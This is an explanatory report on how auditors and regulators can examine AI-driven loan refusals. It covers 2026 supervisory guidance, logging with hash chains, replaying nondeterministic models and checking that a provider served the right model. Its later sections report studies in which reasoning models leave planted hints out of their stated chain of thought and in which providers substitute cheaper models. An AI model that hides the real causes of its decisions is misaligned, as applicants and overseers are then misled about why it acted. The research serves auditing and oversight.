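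On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance. The OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13, and the Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

The new text still covers development, testing, validation and governance. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A conventional credit score fits this definition, but the guidance does not cover either of the two kinds of system that could have refused our applicant.

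One exclusion covers simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based processes, provided that no statistical, economic or financial theory underpins their design or use. A rule engine that divides debts by income and compares the result with 36% may qualify, depending on how the lender chose the 36%. If its analysts set the limit by studying which past borrowers defaulted, a supervisor could reasonably say that a statistical theory underpins the rule. A bank that wants to rely on this exclusion should therefore be able to show how it set its thresholds, which the four-line rule trace doesn't record.

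The other exclusion covers generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions on its own. The agencies said they excluded these technologies because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Unlike the exclusion for rules, this one doesn't imply that the systems are simple enough to need less scrutiny. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out that the agencies expected banks' existing risk management and governance to guide the controls on these systems. The agencies also announced a request for information on how banks use AI.

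Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards. The OCC says non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says non-compliance "alone" will not, which leaves more room to criticise a bank whose poor model controls also cause other problems. Both agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

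So an examiner can't fault a bank merely for departing from the guidance. The examiner can still ask to see the model's documentation, because federal law lets OCC examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. That power doesn't depend on the guidance, but examiners can only review records that exist.

### The OCC's framework for generative and agentic systems

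The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54 and a framework for its examiners. The title refers to "super intelligence", the term US federal documents have used since an executive order this autumn for what they previously called artificial intelligence. It does not imply that a system outperforms people. The OCC says in the framework that it used such systems to help prepare the text, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

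The OCC's framework is mainly about generative and agentic systems, and credit decisions are one of the many uses it covers. Its sixteen components include human oversight, testing, vendor risk, documentation and internal audit. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the framework's wording is mostly permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

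Examiners can use the framework to sort each use of AI into one of four risk tiers. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces the tiers and the OCC's examples, some of which appear here in simplified form:

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly with some or full autonomy; large impact; hard or impossible to reverse | Real-time credit decisions; autonomous payments |
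| 2, high | Acts directly or carries great weight in a decision; a person monitors it and can step in | AI-assisted underwriting; messages to customers that an agent initiates |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible; limited sensitive data | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action and has no access to customer or financial data | General questions from staff |

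A language model that refuses loans by itself would be in tier 1, and one that helps an underwriter decide would be in tier 2. The third tier deserves more suspicion than its name suggests, because a model that summarises a loan file can misstate the applicant's debts, and an officer who reads only the summary could then refuse her for a false reason. The OCC seems aware of this danger, because it warns that human review should not shrink to "a nominal click". Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a reviewer may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject an output.

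The tiering depends on seven factors: the consequences of the decision, whether it is reversible, its customer or financial impact, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance, including whether the bank or a vendor supplies the model. No formula for combining them is mandatory, and no tier has a fixed set of controls.

Explainability is the factor closest to stated reasoning. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), it concerns whether someone can trace an output to a rationale sufficient for legal obligations such as adverse action notices. Regulation B requires the lender to state the factors it actually considered, so a bank can't show that its language model is explainable just because the model supplies a rationale for every refusal. The examiner should ask how the bank knows that the rationale is faithful.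 Poor explainability may put the system in a higher tier, but the framework does not forbid the bank to use it.

Documentation and auditability belong to the framework's "assurance" pillar, which covers evidence that controls keep working. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the aim is to keep records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions. Such an audit trail alone would not establish whether debts or address caused a recommendation.

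The records may also have to show that the system did only what it was approved to do. The OCC suggests that a bank could define a system's permitted uses in testable terms, and examiners may treat activity outside that purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose a bank approves a model only to summarise files, and the model starts adding recommendations that officers follow. An auditor who compared the log with the approved purpose would find a failure, even if every recommendation were sensible. Crowell & Moring advise that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether human oversight was effective.

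The framework suggests that some consequential, fast-changing or highly autonomous uses may warrant more frequent or more thorough internal audit and independent challenge. One reason is that a test goes out of date when a vendor changes the model. Another is that results can vary between runs. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that the OCC encourages testing that allows for a system responding differently to similar prompts. An internal auditor who ran one loan file only once would therefore learn little from a matching answer.

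None of this makes a missing log unlawful. Examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank has to address. Crowell & Moring explain that the OCC and the FDIC narrowed the grounds for these findings from 2 November 2026. A finding now requires either an actual violation of banking or banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets the rule's test of material financial risk. A false adverse action notice could therefore justify a finding, because it breaches Regulation B, while a departure from the framework is not enough. Examiners may be most effective if they ask whether the bank can support the reasons in a particular notice.

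### Canada, IOSCO and the US states

Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), took a different approach from the US agencies. Its guideline E-23 on model risk was published in September 2025 and takes effect on 1 May 2027. It defines models to include AI and machine-learning methods and does not exclude generative AI. OSFI will be able to ask an institution for an inventory of its models and for documentation proportionate to each model's risk. E-23 is not a statute and gives refused applicants no rights, but OSFI can use its supervisory powers against an institution that manages its models badly.

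The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) is an association of national securities regulators and has no authority over firms. Its 2026 supervisory toolkit can affect a broker or fund manager only if a national regulator uses it, and that regulator can demand only what its country's law allows.

US state rules are more useful to individuals, though they help less with bank loans. California's regulations on automated decision-making took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. From then on, a person can ask for a plain-language explanation of the system's logic and of how the business used its output to decide about her. The rules apply where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They cover lending in principle, but California's privacy law exempts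 personal data that fall under the federal financial privacy act, so most consumer loan files are excluded.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. As enacted, if a high-risk AI system contributed to a refusal, the person refused was entitled to a statement of the principal reasons, including how far the system contributed. They could also correct wrong data and appeal. The legislature postponed the law to 30 June 2026 amid a dispute over its contents, so a person's rights under it depend on which text was in force on the date of the decision.

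In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin under which state regulators can ask insurers about the governance, testing and vendors of their AI systems. The bulletin takes effect only in states that adopt it. State bank examiners have had a risk-based AI framework from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors since September 2026, as Steptoe notes.

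### When a model's output becomes audit evidence

The auditors who sign off a bank's accounts care mainly about the loans the bank made, because refused loans never reach the balance sheet. Suppose a language model grades each loan from the borrower's file, and the bank sets aside 1% of the value of low-risk loans and 8% of the value of high-risk loans to cover losses. If the model grades $1,000,000 of high-risk loans as low-risk, the bank sets aside $70,000 too little.

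In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). One of these, AS 1105, defines audit evidence as all the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the audit opinion. There must be enough evidence, and it must be relevant and reliable. Many other countries use ISA 500, a similar standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), and the UK has its own version of it.

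A model's output can be audit evidence under these standards, but the auditor can't simply accept it. When a company produced the information, AS 1105 requires the auditor to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the company's controls over them. A loan grade from a bank's language model counts as information the company produced, and so do the model's reasons for the grade. The auditor can test accuracy and completeness by checking the grade against the borrower's payslips and payment history, but not by reading the reasons and finding them sensible.

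The auditor may not need to know what caused a correct grade, because it supports the figure in the accounts even if the model reached it for a strange reason. Regulation B, by contrast, requires a lender to give the true reasons for a refusal even when the refusal was correct under the lender's policy.

The process matters more if the auditor relies on controls instead of checking many individual loans. PCAOB standards let auditors carry forward earlier tests of a fully automated control under certain conditions, including evidence that the program hasn't changed, because such a control isn't subject to human lapses of attention. This approach suits a deterministic rule engine with good control over changes much better than a language model, because the same version of a model may grade the same file differently on another run and a vendor may replace that version during the year.

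PCAOB amendments that apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 cover electronic information that a company receives from outside. The auditor must understand where the information came from and test whether the company changed it, or test the company's controls over it. If a model extracted a debt figure from a credit agency's report, the original report is better evidence than the extract.

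Auditors also use language models in their own work, for example to read contracts. PCAOB standard AS 1215 requires them to document that work well enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the engagement to understand what they did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The file must also show who performed the work and who reviewed it. In June 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on AI in audit that works through an invented AI tool and discusses how to document such tools. A chain of thought saved in the audit file would help a reviewer see what the tool produced, but the contract remains the evidence of what the parties agreed.

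Internal auditors work for the organisation that made the decision, so they usually have the closest access to it. The Global Internal Audit Standards, in force since January 2025, require information that would let a competent person repeat the work and reach the same conclusions. An audit can meet this requirement even if the language model returns different text each time. An auditor who ran the loan file fifty times and recorded forty-four refusals could expect a colleague to get a similar count and also conclude that the outcome depended partly on chance.

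The table sets out what each of these people can obtain:

| Who can ask | For what | With what force |
|---|---|---|
| Refused US loan applicant | The specific principal reasons | Binding under ECOA and Regulation B; she can sue |
| US consumer refused because of a credit report | The agency's name, a free copy of the report and correction of errors | Binding under FCRA |
| Party to a US lawsuit | Records relevant to the claim | A court can order disclosure |
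| OCC examiner | Any of a national bank's records, and answers from its staff | Binding power to examine; the 2026 guidance and framework add no duties |
| OSFI | A model inventory and documentation in proportion to risk | Guideline from 1 May 2027, backed by supervisory powers |
| Securities regulator using the IOSCO toolkit | Whatever its national law allows | The toolkit itself has no legal force |
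| Californian consumer | The logic of an automated decision and how the business used the output | Binding, with compliance due by 1 January 2027 for existing uses; most consumer loan data are exempt |
| Colorado consumer | Principal reasons, correction and appeal under the 2024 text | Depends on the version in force |
| State insurance regulator | Records of an insurer's AI governance, testing and vendors | Existing examination powers, where the state has adopted the bulletin |
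| Financial-statement auditor | Evidence that the figures in the accounts are right | Standards bind the auditor; a company that withholds evidence risks a qualified opinion or none |
| Internal auditor | Records and staff within the organisation | Depends on the mandate from the organisation's board |

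## Recording a model's decision and running it again

A lender has to decide what to store about a credit decision before anyone complains, and the AI Act doesn't list the fields. A sensible record would contain enough for someone who wasn't there to send the same request to the same system again.

Many organisations would fail this test. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, observe that companies often log only what goes into an AI service and what comes out. A log that would pass the test for the refused loan applicant looks more like this:

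| What to store | In the loan case | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | The full text the software sent, including anything it added, such as the date | A template and a customer number don't show what the model received |
| System instructions | The lender's standing instructions and their version | One changed sentence about debts can change the outcome |
| Retrieved documents | The policy pages the software inserted | The lender may have revised the policy since |
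| Tool calls | The model's query to the credit agency and the reply | The agency may return a different figure next week |
| Model version and route | The dated version, and the service through which the lender reached it | A general product name can refer to different models over time |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and similar settings, and any that the provider rejected or ignored | The requested settings may not be the ones that applied |
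| Random seed | The number that determines the random draws | Without it, a replay makes new draws |
| Engine and hardware | The serving software, its settings and the type of processor | Small numerical differences can change the answer |
| Output | The model's raw text and the decision the software extracted from it | The software may have misread the text |
| Human approval | Who approved the refusal, when, what they saw and what they changed | Otherwise nobody can show that a person reviewed it |

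An experiment in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) shows why the log needs an entry for rejected settings. Suzuki sent identical requests to fourteen commercial deployments, each a particular model reached through a particular service, and asked for a temperature of 0 wherever possible. Eight deployments rejected the setting and used their defaults. Four from Google accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. A log that recorded only "temperature 0" would have been wrong for twelve of the fourteen.

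How often a model's output varies also depends on the service used to reach it. Claude Haiku 4.5's full output varied on 31 of 70 requests through Anthropic's own service, but on only 2 of 70 through Amazon's.

### Chaining the entries together

A log is weak evidence if the lender could have edited it after the complaint. Hash chaining makes later edits visible. A hash function turns any text into a number of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changed text almost certainly gives a different one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash.

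We can check a toy version by hand. The chain starts with a hash of 1. To get each new hash, we multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number in the new entry and keep the last three digits.

```
ENTRY 1  monthly debt payments  1250    7 × 1   + 1250 = 1257    hash 257
ENTRY 2  model version            42    7 × 257 +   42 = 1841    hash 841
ENTRY 3  approved by staff no.   417    7 × 841 +  417 = 6304    hash 304
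```

If someone later changes the debt figure to 1,350 to make the refusal look safer, entry 1 hashes to 357, which doesn't match the stored 257. If the forger replaces that hash as well, entry 2 hashes to 541 instead of 841. Replacing that one makes entry 3 hash to 204 instead of 304. The forger has to rewrite every later hash, and the last one still differs from the original.

The hash chain only helps if someone outside the lender's control knows the last hash. Otherwise, anyone who controls the whole log can recompute every hash and produce a consistent forged chain. If the lender gave the original last hash, 304, to a regulator or a timestamping service on the day, comparing it with the forged chain's last hash, 204, reveals the forgery.

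The same precaution reveals a shortened log. If someone deletes entry 3, the remaining two entries still pass every check, and only a person who knows that the chain had reached 304 can tell that an entry is missing. Recomputing the chain reveals entries cut from the start or the middle of a log, but not from the end, although Ojewale and colleagues state that an auditor can use it to confirm that nobody has truncated the log. Anchoring the log to an outside service, as they suggest, makes cuts from the end detectable too.

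The toy function also has a weakness that real ones are designed to avoid. A forger who changed the debts to 1,350 and the model version to 342 would still get 841 for entry 2, so entry 3 would not change. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a compensating change for SHA-256, the function that Ojewale and colleagues use.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the credit agency's figure of 1,250 was wrong when it was recorded, the chain preserves the wrong figure. Entry 3 shows that someone using account 417 approved the refusal, but not that this person opened the file. The chain also doesn't include events that nobody logged.

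### An audit trail in three layers

Ojewale and colleagues build their audit trail around such a chain and divide it into three layers, called capture, store and use.

In the capture layer, small pieces of code attached to the organisation's existing software log relevant events, such as a request to the model or a change of prompt template. Staff add entries when they approve a deployment, waive a normal control or attest, for example, that a licence covers the training data. Each staff entry records the person responsible, the reason and the scope.

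The store layer keeps the events in an append-only log. Every event has the same core fields, including the time, the actor, the event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and the two hashes that link it to the chain. In the use layer, an auditor can verify the chain, filter it by deployment or date, and export the relevant part. An industry could add its own rules to this core, such as requiring an approval event before any deployment.

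The researchers also wrote a small Python library to show that the design works with common tools. They report no trials with practising auditors, so it isn't yet known how much such a trail speeds up a real investigation. The library's component for live requests also records too little for replay. It stores hashes of the request and the response, the time taken and, at most, a short preview. An auditor could use the hashes to confirm that a text the lender provides is the one the model received, but couldn't recover a lost text from them. A lender that wants to replay decisions has to keep the full text as well.

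### Personal data and evidence held by vendors

Loan files contain personal data, which the GDPR gives people a right to have erased in many circumstances, so a log that nobody can change is a bad place for their full text. Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting only hashes and redacted summaries in the audit trail, with pointers to fuller logs under stricter access controls. The lender can then delete a file from the restricted log without breaking the chain of hashes.

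A plain hash can still reveal short pieces of data. Anyone who has the hash of a monthly debt figure can hash every whole number up to 10,000 and see which one matches. The usual protection is to attach a long random number to the data before hashing, keep that number with the file, and delete both together.

After that, nobody can replay the decision or check a copy of the file against the chain. The GDPR lets a lender keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim, so the lender should set its retention periods with possible disputes in mind.

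Auditing a decision is harder when the lender buys its model from a vendor. The lender has the legal duty to explain a refusal, but Jankov and Piernot point out that the software supplier, the cloud provider and the model's developer may each hold part of the evidence. Ojewale and colleagues propose signed pointers for such cases. The vendor gives the lender a digitally signed reference to an entry in the vendor's own log, along with a few details that are safe to share, such as the model version and some hashes. If the vendor later produces the entry, an auditor can check that it matches the reference.

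But a signed pointer doesn't oblige the vendor to produce anything. The lender needs a contract for that, and would be wise to negotiate a fixed model version, notice of changes, a retention period as long as its own, and access for auditors. Even a good contract may not keep the model available, since Suzuki notes that providers retire hosted versions on a few months' notice. CK's dispute with Dun & Bradstreet Austria lasted more than five years, so a lender may have only the stored output by the time a court asks for a replay.

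### Why identical requests get different answers

Even with a complete log, an auditor who sends the stored request again may get a different answer. This is unsurprising if the temperature is above 0 and there is no fixed seed. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, but rounding can still change the answer.

Computers handle these scores as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Imagine a machine that keeps three digits and has to add 10.0 and four lots of 0.04:

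```
Large number first:   10.0 + 0.04 = 10.04, rounded to 10.0   (three more times, still 10.0)
Small numbers first:  0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.16
                      10.0 + 0.16 = 10.16, rounded to 10.2
```

If this sum is the score of "refused", and "approved" has a score of 10.1, the order of addition determines whether the applicant gets her loan. Real systems usually keep more digits in their running totals, so the differences are much smaller and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. But a long text has many near-ties, and once one token differs, the model continues from a different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially pronounced in models that write a chain of thought, where a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

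Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that a popular explanation for the changing order is mostly wrong. The explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. But when the lab had a GPU multiply the same two matrices 1,000 times, the result was exactly the same each time.

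The lab attributes the difference in results to the load on the server instead. To save time, a server processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for small and large batches. The server may therefore add the numbers for the applicant's file in one order when it is quiet and in another when it is busy. The contents of the other customers' files don't enter the calculation for hers, but the number of files in the batch affects the rounding.

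To measure the effect, the lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. The 1,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

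The lab then replaced the server's kernels with batch-invariant ones. Kernels are small programs that carry out single operations on a GPU, and the batch-invariant ones add up the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard settings, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the lab had improved one kernel.

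A biography can vary far more than a loan decision, so the figure of 80 is a poor guide to how often a refusal would become an approval. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, used a test with short, checkable answers. When they changed only the server load, the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%) changed.

### How repeatable models are in 2026

Suzuki's experiment is closer to credit decisions. Each of the fourteen deployments judged whether documents about a blood glucose meter met a stated requirement, and returned a label such as "Satisfied", a reason and quoted evidence. Suzuki sent 70 such requests five times on each of two days. Twelve deployments changed at least one label, including those running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Most deployments used their default sampling, so rounding isn't the only possible cause, and Suzuki doesn't claim to know the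 causes.

The cited passages changed more often than the labels. Through Anthropic's service, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 of the 70 requests within a day, but cited different passages on 23. An auditor who replays a refusal may therefore get the same outcome with different reasons. Gemini 3.8 Flash kept all its labels within each day but changed one or two from the first day to the second under the same model name, a change that an auditor would miss by running every replay in one afternoon.

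An organisation that runs its own model can reproduce its outputs much more reliably. Suzuki served Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), with batch-invariant kernels, and all 700 outputs exactly matched their repeats. Without those kernels, when eight requests arrived at a time, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label varied on 5. The run took 18% longer with the batch-invariant kernels.

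Exact replay also depended on the hardware. When Suzuki ran the complete assessment process on a different type of GPU, 34 of 776 labels changed. Nobody outside Suzuki's company has yet reproduced this work.

Speed has been the main obstacle to wider use. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needed determinism could cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%, and *CoRun* (2026) reported losses of up to 74% from batch-invariant kernels. Xin and colleagues' system loses much less speed because it keeps fast kernels and fixes only the choices between them that used to depend on the batch. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a server with standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs. These timings come from two models on one type of hardware, after tuning for each kind of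 workload.

The built-in modes don't always work, either. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of built-in modes and settings, requiring the same prompt, configuration and sampler state to give exactly the same scores at every position, however the server scheduled its work. Three combinations passed every test on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four failed some tests on the smaller Gemma 3 4B. A difference in scores doesn't necessarily change the text. Still, an auditor who finds "deterministic mode: on" in a log should ask for repeated runs under varying load. Their own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons, though it was slower than the standard modes.

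### Checking that the provider ran the right model

An auditor learns little about the original decision from a replay if the provider didn't run the model named in the log. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a market in which resellers and aggregators pass requests among dozens of deployments. A provider can save money by substituting an older or smaller model, or a quantized one, whose weights are stored with fewer digits. Providers also make honest mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a fault in Anthropic's service that produced Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts and went unnoticed for weeks.

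If the provider and the checker can both run the model deterministically, the checker can repeat the request and compare the results bit by bit, as *EigenAI* (2026) proposes for settling disputes.

Karvonen and colleagues developed a method, Token-DiFR, that tolerates small rounding differences. It uses the fact that many serving programs pick a token by adding random noise to every score and taking the highest total:

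chosen token = the token i with the largest z_i + T · g_i

Here z_i is the token's score, T is the temperature and g_i is the noise, which the seed determines. A checker who knows the seed feeds the provider's text through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the copy would have chosen at each position. If the provider's token is different, the checker measures how far its total falls below that of the copy's choice. A shortfall of 0.01 is probably due to rounding, while many large shortfalls suggest a different model or different settings.

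In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. With 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had quantized the model to 4 bits, but detecting subtler changes took thousands. For one model, the normal differences between GPU types hid a temperature change of 0.1. A one-word decision such as "refuse" is far too short for this check, so the method is better suited to testing a provider's service over many outputs than to verifying one refusal.

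Other methods need fewer tokens because the provider also sends fingerprints of the values inside the network. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run the correct model over it afterwards and send matching fingerprints. These would show that the model had processed the text, but not that it had written it.

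All these checks require a copy of the weights, which a lender that uses a closed model doesn't have. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods, found only one defence against dishonest serving that a customer can use alone. It compares samples from the provider with samples from the original weights. With a closed model, the customer can only compare the provider's current answers with its earlier ones. This may show that something has changed, but not whether the provider was running the right model to begin with.

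Cryptographic proofs could in principle solve this problem, but Karvonen and colleagues cite estimates that one existing method would take about 41 days of computation for a 2,000-token answer from a mid-sized model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for a proof that anyone could check on an ordinary computer and that would cover hidden instructions and the sampling rule without revealing the weights. Unless providers adopt something like it, a lender using a closed model has to rely on the provider's word, backed by a contract and signed logs.

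### Two hundred replays of one refusal

Suppose the lender uses a commercial model without a fixed seed. An auditor sends the applicant's stored request 200 times over several days and gets 188 refusals and 12 approvals. That is an approval rate of 6%, but another 200 runs would probably give a slightly different count. The Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing this uncertainty, is

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

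where p is the observed rate of 0.06, n is 200, and z is 1.96 for a confidence level of 95%. This works out at 0.068 ± 0.034, or from 3.5% to 10.2%.

The auditor may conclude that the outcome depended partly on chance. If 1,000 people had submitted this same file, the lender would have approved roughly 35 to 102 of them. The auditor may also conclude that the 200 replays give no reason to doubt the log, because the system usually refuses this file. The replays would not have contradicted a logged approval either, because the system sometimes approves the file.

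An outcome that never recurs is more suspicious. If the log showed an approval and all 200 replays ended in refusal, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the approval rate was below 1.5%, which is the solution of (1 − p)^200 = 0.05. The auditor would then have reason to check whether the input, the model version or the log was wrong. A handful of runs establishes much less. By the same calculation, as Suzuki notes, the chance of a different answer on any one run could still be as high as 45% after five identical answers.

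The 6% is the share of replays that ended in approval, not the probability that the refusal was wrong. If the applicant's debt payments really are 1,250, she is over the lender's limit, and the 12 approvals are the mistakes. The interval covers only the uncertainty from using a limited number of runs. If the provider has changed the model since the decision, all 200 replays tested a different model from the one that refused her.

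On a deterministic server with the original seed, one replay would be enough. If it produced an approval, either the auditor hadn't restored the original configuration or the log was wrong.

If the lender runs such a server and the replay reproduces the original refusal exactly, including the paragraph about the applicant's debts, the auditor has strong evidence that this input, model and configuration produce this text. But if the real cause was her address, the server would still return the same misleading paragraph every time. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail offers traceability "but not causal explanation", and Suzuki similarly notes that a deterministic system can repeat a wrong assessment perfectly.

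Exact replay makes counterfactual tests easier to interpret. When identical requests always get identical answers, any difference in the answers must come from what the auditor changed, such as the address.

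## Testing whether the stated reasoning drove the answer

A counterfactual test can show whether an applicant's address affects the outcome, but not whether the model's stated reasoning is faithful. To test faithfulness, an auditor has to check whether the reasoning mentions a factor known to have affected the answer, or edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Researchers have developed several such tests since 2023, mostly using quiz questions rather than loan files.

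### Planting a hint

The most common test uses a cause that the tester has put there on purpose. The tester asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". Some answers switch to the hinted option. Among those, the tester counts how many chains of thought mention the hint:

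mention rate = M / S

where S is the number of answers that switched to the hinted option and M is the number of those whose chain of thought mentions the hint. Researchers usually call this the faithfulness rate, but it covers only one known cause.

Some of these answers would have switched anyway, because models can give different answers to identical requests. Switches to options that the hint did not favour give an idea of how many. If O answers switched to those options and each question has k options, a simple correction is

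corrected mention rate = M / ( S − O / (k − 2) )

Suppose a tester uses 100 questions with four options each. With the hint, 60 answers stay the same, 30 switch to the hinted option and 10 switch to one of the other two. The chain of thought mentions the hint in 12 of the 30 cases, so the raw mention rate is 40%. The 10 switches to other options average 5 per option, so about 5 of the 30 switches to the hinted option were probably also due to chance. Excluding those 5 gives a corrected rate of 12 / 25, or 48%. This assumes that chance switches land equally often on each option and that the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint in those cases. With only 30 answers, the 95% Wilson interval for the raw rate runs from about 25% to 58%.

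A loan decision has only two outcomes, so an auditor can't count switches to a third answer to estimate how often the decision changes by chance. The auditor needs control runs in which the input is unchanged. In the last section's replays, 12 of 200 such runs approved the loan. If planting a note from a branch manager in favour of the loan raised that to 50 of 200, about 38 of those approvals would be due to the note.

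### What the hint tests found

In an early version of the test from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the exercise with models trained to write a long chain of thought (summarised in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, 2025). The hints included a professor's opinion, fake metadata containing the answer, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint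 were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave R1 445 logic puzzles. R1 mentioned strong harmful hints in 94.6% of cases but helpful hints in fewer than 2%. It also rechecked its answers significantly less often when given a helpful hint, which suggests that these hints affected its work even though it rarely mentioned them. This is a problem for auditors, because a shortcut that usually gives the right outcome may be the least likely to appear in the stated reasoning.

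The largest of these experiments, Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), covers 12 open-weight models, some from early 2026. Each model answered 498 exam-style questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. Young counted every switch to the hinted answer as an effect of the hint, with no correction for chance. In the 10,276 switches that followed a text hint, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

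These figures depend heavily on what counts as a mention. For the 69.7%, a single language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Young's other method, which gave 82.6%, accepted certain key phrases automatically and sent only the remaining texts to a panel of three models. For hints from a professor, one method gave 53.9%, among the lowest rates for any kind of hint, and the other gave 97.3%, the highest. Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh of the twelve models by one method and first by the other, although Young concludes that relative rankings are stable across the two.

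DeepSeek R1 shows how little a single published rate means:

| Test of DeepSeek R1 | Mention rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, all hints | 39% |
| Anthropic, more troubling hints such as unauthorised access | 19% |
| Cornish and Rogers, strong harmful hint | 94.6% |
| Cornish and Rogers, helpful hints | under 2% |
| Young, judged by reliance on the hint | 74.8% |
| Young, key phrases and a panel | 94.8% |

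Young attributes the gap between 39% and 74.8% to more explicit hints, a different way of judging and possible updates to the hosted model.

The result also depends on which text the auditor reads. In a rougher count of keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression. Another possible explanation is that the prompt asked the models to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to discuss hints in the final answer. Either way, a lender that keeps only the final answer, or whose provider doesn't return the raw chain of thought, may lack the text that mentions the cause.

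### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the chain of thought

Hint tests examine what the stated reasoning mentions. To test whether the reasoning affects the answer, researchers can change it and let the model continue from the changed version. Tamera Lanham and colleagues used this approach in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cutting off the chain of thought after each sentence in turn and asking for an immediate answer. If the answer stopped changing after the second sentence of ten, the remaining eight were probably written to justify a conclusion the model had already reached.

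The researchers also inserted mistakes into the stated reasoning and reworded it. If the answer depends on a step, a mistake inserted there should change the answer. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning should leave the answer the same, unless the exact wording carried information that a human reader can't see.

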